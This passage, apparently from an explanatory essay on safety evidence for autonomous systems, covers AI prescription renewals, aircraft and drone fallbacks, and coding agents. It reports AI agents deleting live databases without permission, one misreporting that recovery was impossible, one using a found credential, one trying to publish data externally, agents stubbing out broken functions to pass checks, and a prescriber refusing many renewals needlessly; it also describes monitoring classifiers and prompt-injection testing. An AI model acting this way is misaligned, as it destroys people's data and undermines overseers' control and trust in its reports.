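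Reviews would also be more informative if reviewers made their own decision before seeing the software's. They need information that the software didn't collect, too. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the software and the doctor reading its notes will make the same mistake. In May, Utah considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state's presentation to the board lists stronger requirements on records among the changes to the pilot.

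The patient numbers in the schedule are small. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a seriously harmful error would show only that such errors affect fewer than 1.2% of patients. If there were still none after all 1,250 patients, the bound would be 0.24%, which allows up to 240 such errors in every 100,000 patients.

The later samples are even weaker. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. A 5% random sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. The doctors would use their hours better by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals.

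The software also errs towards caution. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of those refusals unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but the retuned software would approve cases the old version refused, and the earlier reviews are little evidence of how well it would judge them.

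Utah has tightened the process for newer pilot programs. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), two of the three companies approved in October need written permission before they reduce human oversight, and a doctor chosen by the medical board oversees Nolla's reviews. Nolla may prescribe only eight creams and other topical treatments, so its errors should be milder and show up sooner than those from wrongly renewing a heart drug.

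According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft state law from November would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches the patient. A doctor who checks a renewal after the pharmacy has filled it would not meet that definition. The distinction is useful because later review can improve the system but may come too late for the patient.

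### Where medicine departs from driving

Narrow limits and staged release work in medicine much as they do for self-driving cars. Restricting a system to a short list of drugs is a kind of operating limit, and the system needs new evidence for each new hospital, as a car does for each new city. But medical errors take longer to surface than crashes, so a clean early record is weaker evidence of safety.

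Suppose harm from a bad renewal takes a year on average to surface, at a steady rate, and a pilot spreads its renewals evenly over three months. Only about 12% of the harm will have appeared by the end of the pilot's three months. If 1,250 patients have had no known harm by then, the upper bound is about 2% instead of 0.24%. Utah's report of no serious safety incidents after about three months is therefore reassuring mainly about errors that cause harm quickly.

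Teams running a pilot deployment can allow for this by waiting between stages until slow errors have had time to show, even if they have already treated enough patients. They can also look for earlier signs, such as abnormal blood tests, though these may mislead in the same way as near-misses on the road.

Medicine also has no ready human benchmark like crashes per mile, because nobody routinely counts how often doctors renew a drug they should have stopped. Counting renewals would also give a vitamin the same weight as a blood thinner. A better study would compare hospital admissions and deaths over a year, separately for each type of drug, between patients whose prescriptions an AI renewed and similar patients whose doctors renewed them.

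The human fallback may also get worse with time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. A hospital that counts on its doctors to take over from the AI should still measure how well they work without it.

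### Why an aircraft needs a fallback that flies

An airliner that loses a vital system has to stay under control until it reaches a runway, which can take hours on some ocean routes. A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion, compared with 1 in 400,000 during a car's 90-second drive to an exit.

Air France Flight 447 shows that handing control to people is not always a safe fallback. In 2009, ice crystals blocked all three of the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic. This was a common-cause failure, so the redundant probes gave no protection. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, leaving two co-pilots to fly. According to the French accident investigators' final report (2012), the captain returned about a minute and a half later, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after that,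 killing all 228 people aboard.

Aviation's closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is a fallback system that can land some small aircraft without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 2020, chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control and lands the plane. In December 2025 it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, which Garmin called the system's first complete use in a real emergency.

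### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner during cruise while the other sleeps, as a possible step towards having only one pilot aboard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied whether either arrangement could be as safe as today's two-pilot crews. Its work included experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024, which examined pilots' workload, awareness and handling of failures.

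According to AIN (2025), the study concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacity, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking, in which one pilot notices the other's mistakes. The headline goes too far, because the agency found insufficient evidence and left room to reconsider. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide autonomous backups.

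A rule of thumb from aviation medicine shows how much a second pilot adds to safety. A pilot with a 1% chance of sudden incapacity in a year has roughly a one in a million chance in any hour. The rule assumes that only a tenth of flying time is critical, and that a second pilot would fail to save the aircraft once in 100 such emergencies. Multiplying these figures gives one crash per billion hours, the same as the limit for other catastrophic failures.

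If nobody else could fly the plane, a pilot's incapacity at any point in the flight would be fatal, and such accidents would happen about once per million hours. An automatic landing system would have to work 999 times out of 1,000 to bring that rate back to one per billion. Engineers could plausibly test that, since by the rule of three they would need about 3,000 varied landings without a failure. Cross-checking is harder to replace, because the system would also have to notice when a healthy pilot is making a mistake.

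A trial on real flights could not settle whether a smaller crew is as safe overall. If two-pilot crews have one fatal accident every five million flights, showing that a smaller crew is no worse would take 15 million flights without a fatal accident. EASA therefore has to rely on simulators and analysis. It is right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard that already works.

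### One supervisor for many drones

Delivery drones have gone further, partly because nobody is aboard and a small drone can do less damage. Under the ordinary US rules for small commercial drones, a pilot may fly only one at a time and must keep it in sight. Flying one out of sight usually requires an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Delivery companies have obtained special approvals that let one person remotely supervise several drones that fly themselves.

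The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. According to the training company Pilot Institute, it would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating company and set stricter requirements for flights over more densely populated areas. Companies would no longer need a waiver for each operation.

The hardest dispute is over the proposal to give drones priority over some crewed aircraft, which would reverse a basic rule of the air. DroneXL (2026) blames this for the FAA missing its February 2026 deadline. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Pilots may not be able to see a drone that has priority over them, so the drone should still be able to avoid them.

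The supervisor is too slow to prevent most crashes. In December 2024, two Amazon drones fell within minutes of each other at a test range in Oregon. Bloomberg reported, from federal investigators' records, that rain had caused wrong readings from their distance sensors. The software registered the drones as on the ground and cut the motors more than 180 feet up. A fall from that height takes three to four seconds. More supervisors would not have helped, because both drones had the same fault, but an independent check that each drone was on the ground might have prevented the crashes.

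A surge of requests is more dangerous for drones than for driverless cars, because a waiting car would block a street, while a waiting drone uses up its limited battery power. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each with ten minutes of reserve power, and a sudden storm means all 20 need a decision. At a minute per decision, the last ten drones would run out of power and fall before their turn came.

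Each drone must therefore be able to choose a landing site and reach it without an answer from its supervisor. The company should test this with the whole fleet in the air, the network down and the usual landing sites occupied, and should assign each supervisor no more drones than the tests covered.

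## Applying the method to software agents

Karpathy told Patel that production software, which customers depend on, needs the same care as driving. He called the possible harm "almost unbounded" because one mistake can create a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He exempted "vibe coding", in which people let an AI system write casual projects that nobody relies on.

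Patel added that a coding agent writes so much that even a very low error rate would produce frequent mistakes. Suppose an engineer makes ten changes each working day and one in 10,000 breaks something important. That engineer would cause a serious failure about every four years. An agent with the same error rate that makes 1,000 changes a day would cause one every ten days.

The comparison with driving holds for some of an agent's actions but not others, so an operator has to sort them. The usual objection to the comparison is that developers can roll back most software errors. A programmer who breaks a web page, for example, can restore the old version within minutes. Karpathy himself agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", though he was discussing how fast industries could adopt AI rather than how easily people could undo its errors.

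### Sorting an agent's actions

| Can anyone undo it? | Examples | Main safeguards | How the safeguards can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, at once | An edit to code under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Version history, automated tests | Nobody notices the error before customers use the code |
| Yes, at a cost | A changed setting on a live service | Trial runs, gradual release, snapshots | The trial differs from the live service, or the agent can delete the snapshots |
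| No | A payment, a sent message, disclosed data, a deletion with no backup | Delayed execution, narrow permissions, spending caps, human approval | Nobody checks during the delay, or the reviewer approves by habit |

An agent can do most work of the first kind unsupervised. The main risk is that an edit becomes harder to undo once it goes live. If faulty code charges 500 customers twice, restoring the old code takes a minute but doesn't return their money. The operator should therefore treat releasing code separately from editing it and put stronger safeguards on releases.

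Before changing a live service, an operator can do a trial run, which lists what a command would do without carrying it out. The list is only as accurate as the records it is based on, and someone has to read it. The operator can also apply the change to 1% of customers first, which limits the damage, just as putting new driving software on only a few cars does.

Databases partly solve the problem of half-finished jobs by grouping changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A transaction can't include an email or a bank transfer, so the agent should leave those until the rest of the job has succeeded.

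### One bad change a day

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day to a company's database and 0.1% of them, or about one a day, destroy data. If the company takes a snapshot every hour and keeps it where the agent can't reach it, the company loses at most about an hour of data when staff notice a deletion immediately. Without snapshots, it may lose all its data.

Even with hourly snapshots, 365 deletions a year would destroy about 180 hours' worth of data, or 2% of everything the company records, because the average deletion happens half an hour after the last snapshot. Taking a snapshot every five minutes would cut the loss to about 15 hours' worth. The company would also need to make the agent more reliable, because its staff would still have to restore the database every day.

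Snapshots are less useful when errors are found late. If staff notice an error after eight hours, going back to the last good snapshot can discard up to nine hours of everyone's work, unless they can restore only the damaged records. If the company keeps snapshots for a week and staff notice an error after ten days, no clean copy is left.

Keeping the snapshots where the agent can't reach them matters most. Suppose one destructive change in 100 also deletes the snapshots, because the same password controls both them and the live data. The company would then lose everything about once every 100 days. This is another common-cause failure, and taking snapshots more often wouldn't prevent it.

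### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin did get his data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, but he credits the rollback in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Either way, the agent's answer was wrong, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. An operator should practise restoring data before anything goes wrong, to find out what it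 can recover.

Replit responded by automatically separating the databases used for development from those used by customers. It also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

The second case, from February 2026, is unusually well documented. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He describes the sequence in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he published as alexeyondata:

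1. Grigorev added the new site to the setup that already ran his course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised keeping them apart.
2. He had changed computers and left behind a file that Terraform, a tool for building and removing cloud systems, uses to record what exists. Without it, Terraform began building everything again.
3. He noticed, cancelled the job and told the agent to delete the duplicates.
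4. He copied over his old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the real platform.
5. The agent proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command to finish the cleanup. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

The command deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic snapshots. AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the incident and attributed it to a small setup mistake on the new laptop.

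Grigorev was present throughout and still didn't prevent the deletion. He read the agent's proposal but hadn't noticed that the record had changed, so he shared the agent's mistaken belief about what the command would delete. A list of the resources to be deleted would have given him a better chance of catching the mistake than the agent's explanation did.

He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, a program builds a database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to confirm that the backup can be restored. He has also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and he runs every destructive command himself.

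In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in nine seconds. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found a token (a stored credential that programs use to log in) on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent was trying to fix something unrelated.

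The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Deletions made on Railway's website took 48 hours to become final, but the agent used an older API that deleted data immediately. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said the same request had deleted the volume's backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

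All three owners got their data back, but two depended on copies that they couldn't see and that their provider controlled. The losses could easily have been permanent.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes final. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to every deletion, however it is requested. Abdelwahab explains that the system marks the volume and schedules its deletion, and the user can cancel until the scheduled time.

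The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the error. If they take 12 hours on average, and are equally likely to notice in each hour that passes, a 48-hour delay lets them catch 98% of errors. If they take a week on average, they catch only 25%. Weekends are a particular problem, because a deletion requested at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most people are back at work.

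A delay also works better for deletions than for payments and messages. When data disappears, the service that uses it usually breaks, and somebody complains while there is still time to restore it. A payment waiting in a queue has no visible effect until it goes out, so holding payments for a day helps only if a person or a separate program checks them during that day.

Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do. An agent that fixes a website's layout doesn't need access to the customer database, and one that prepares reports may only need to read it. But limiting the agent's own account isn't enough if the agent can find other credentials, like the token on the user's computer in the PocketOS case. The operator should run the agent on a machine that holds only the agent's own credentials.

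Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access, as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Limiting an agent's permissions also can't stop it from misusing access that its job requires. For example, an agent that corrects prices has to be able to change them, so it can also set every price to zero.

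A spending cap limits the total loss when individual payments can't be recovered. If an agent may spend $1,000 a day, the company can lose at most $1,000 a day from its payments. But if the company runs 100 copies of the agent, each with its own cap, a shared fault could cost $100,000 in a day, so the company needs a cap on their combined spending. A spending cap also doesn't prevent harm that requires little spending, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger.

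Disclosed data is the hardest case because no snapshot can recover it and the system keeps working normally after the leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt, and Anthropic now puts sending secrets or code externally in a category that the check is meant never to approve. Blocking the whole category is sensible because an unnecessary block wastes only a few minutes, while a leak is permanent.

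### What human approval catches

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, but it is easy to overestimate. According to Anthropic, developers using Claude Code must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, and they approve 97% of the requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably safe. But many users also bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules allowing some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

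Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a practice environment. During each session, Anthropic replaced one harmless permission request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with those of "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier judges whether each action is safe or risky.

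| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 137 | 13% |
| Only the classifier | 800 | 76% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10% |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The results suggest that a person adds little as a second check on every action. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

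Working developers may not do quite this badly. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a feature that lets its agent run for longer. Its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are hard to interpret, because the sessions weren't a random sample and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

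In the example of one destructive change a day, a person checking 1,000 requests for ten seconds each would need nearly three hours a day. At the testers' rate, those checks would reduce destructive changes from seven a week to six. The classifier would reduce them to about one every nine days, but the company would still need its snapshots.

The classifier also has to resist deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each against auto mode, and none worked. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4% if each attack counts as one test, or about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count separately. The 4% bound is more appropriate because ten attempts at the same attack are hardly separate tests.

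People probably review better when they see fewer, more meaningful requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans. If only ten of the agent's 1,000 daily changes are irreversible, a reviewer could spend two minutes on each of those ten and finish in 20 minutes.

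Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* leaves three or four sessions running while he writes code, then switches back to approving each action when the work affects other teams. An operator with many agents should spread these reviews out, because a surge of review requests would create the same kind of queue that stranded Waymo's cars.

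### How agents rewrote Bun in 11 days

With the right safeguards, agents can work fast without a person approving each step. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and by 2026 it contained 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this would have taken three engineers about a year. Agents did it in 11 days in May, with up to 64 running at once, for about $165,000.

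Sumner began with a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, which made them less likely to repeat its mistakes. But they ran on the same model as the first agent, so they could still miss the same errors.

The test suite was a more independent check. It predated the rewrite and made more than a million checks on some platforms. It was written in a third language, so it could run unchanged on both versions of Bun. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

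The work needed supervision. Sumner spent most of his time reading the output and correcting the process that produced it, rather than approving commands. Two minutes into the full run, agents started using version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced broken functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds, which stopped the problem within hours.

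He also kept merging the code separate from releasing it. He merged the Rust version on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. When he wrote in July, the general release had not yet happened. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version was in use.

The rewrite passed every test but still had errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all of which his team has fixed. In one, Rust removed a necessary step from the version customers use but kept it in the version for developers. In another, a temporary value cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. Both errors are typical of the long tail because they appeared only under conditions the tests didn't cover.

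Bun is a favourable case because almost everything the agents did was reversible until the release, and the old version defined what the new one should do. Less importantly, Sumner isn't a neutral source, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of one of its models. A company that wants to copy the approach should first check whether its own tests would catch a serious mistake, for example by introducing mistakes deliberately and counting how many the tests detect.

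### What cars have that agents lack

A robotaxi has fixed operating limits, whereas a coding agent can use any system its credentials give it access to. The PocketOS agent moved from a routine task to the company's live data without anyone deciding to let it. Operators can set similar limits for agents by listing the systems each one may use and the actions it may take, and blocking everything else. Adding a system to that list should require new evidence, as should expanding a robotaxi's operating limits.

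Driving also has a human benchmark, but nobody routinely counts how often engineers delete live databases, or how many changes they make between deletions. METR's time horizons don't provide one, since they don't measure harm. Anthropic's study compares two ways of supervising an agent, so it doesn't show whether the agent is safer than an engineer doing the same job.

A large company could build a benchmark from its own records. It would count destructive errors per 1,000 changes for engineers and agents, separately for each kind of action, and record how long recovery took. It should also compare errors per day, because an agent that has a tenth of an engineer's error rate but makes 100 times as many changes will cause ten times as many errors.

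The third difference is that US operators of driverless cars have to report crashes to NHTSA, while no comparable US scheme collects every case in which an agent deletes a database. Data-breach laws do require companies to report some leaks of personal information. The three deletions above became public because the owners wrote about them, so nobody can use them to calculate how common such errors are.

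Voluntary records can also be wrong about the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that describes "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered everything. A useful report would give how many changes the agent had made, what permissions it held, how long it took somebody to notice, and what data was still missing after recovery. Companies can record all four for their own agents now. They can include errors that a snapshot or a delay made harmless, since the same error may do permanent damage next time.
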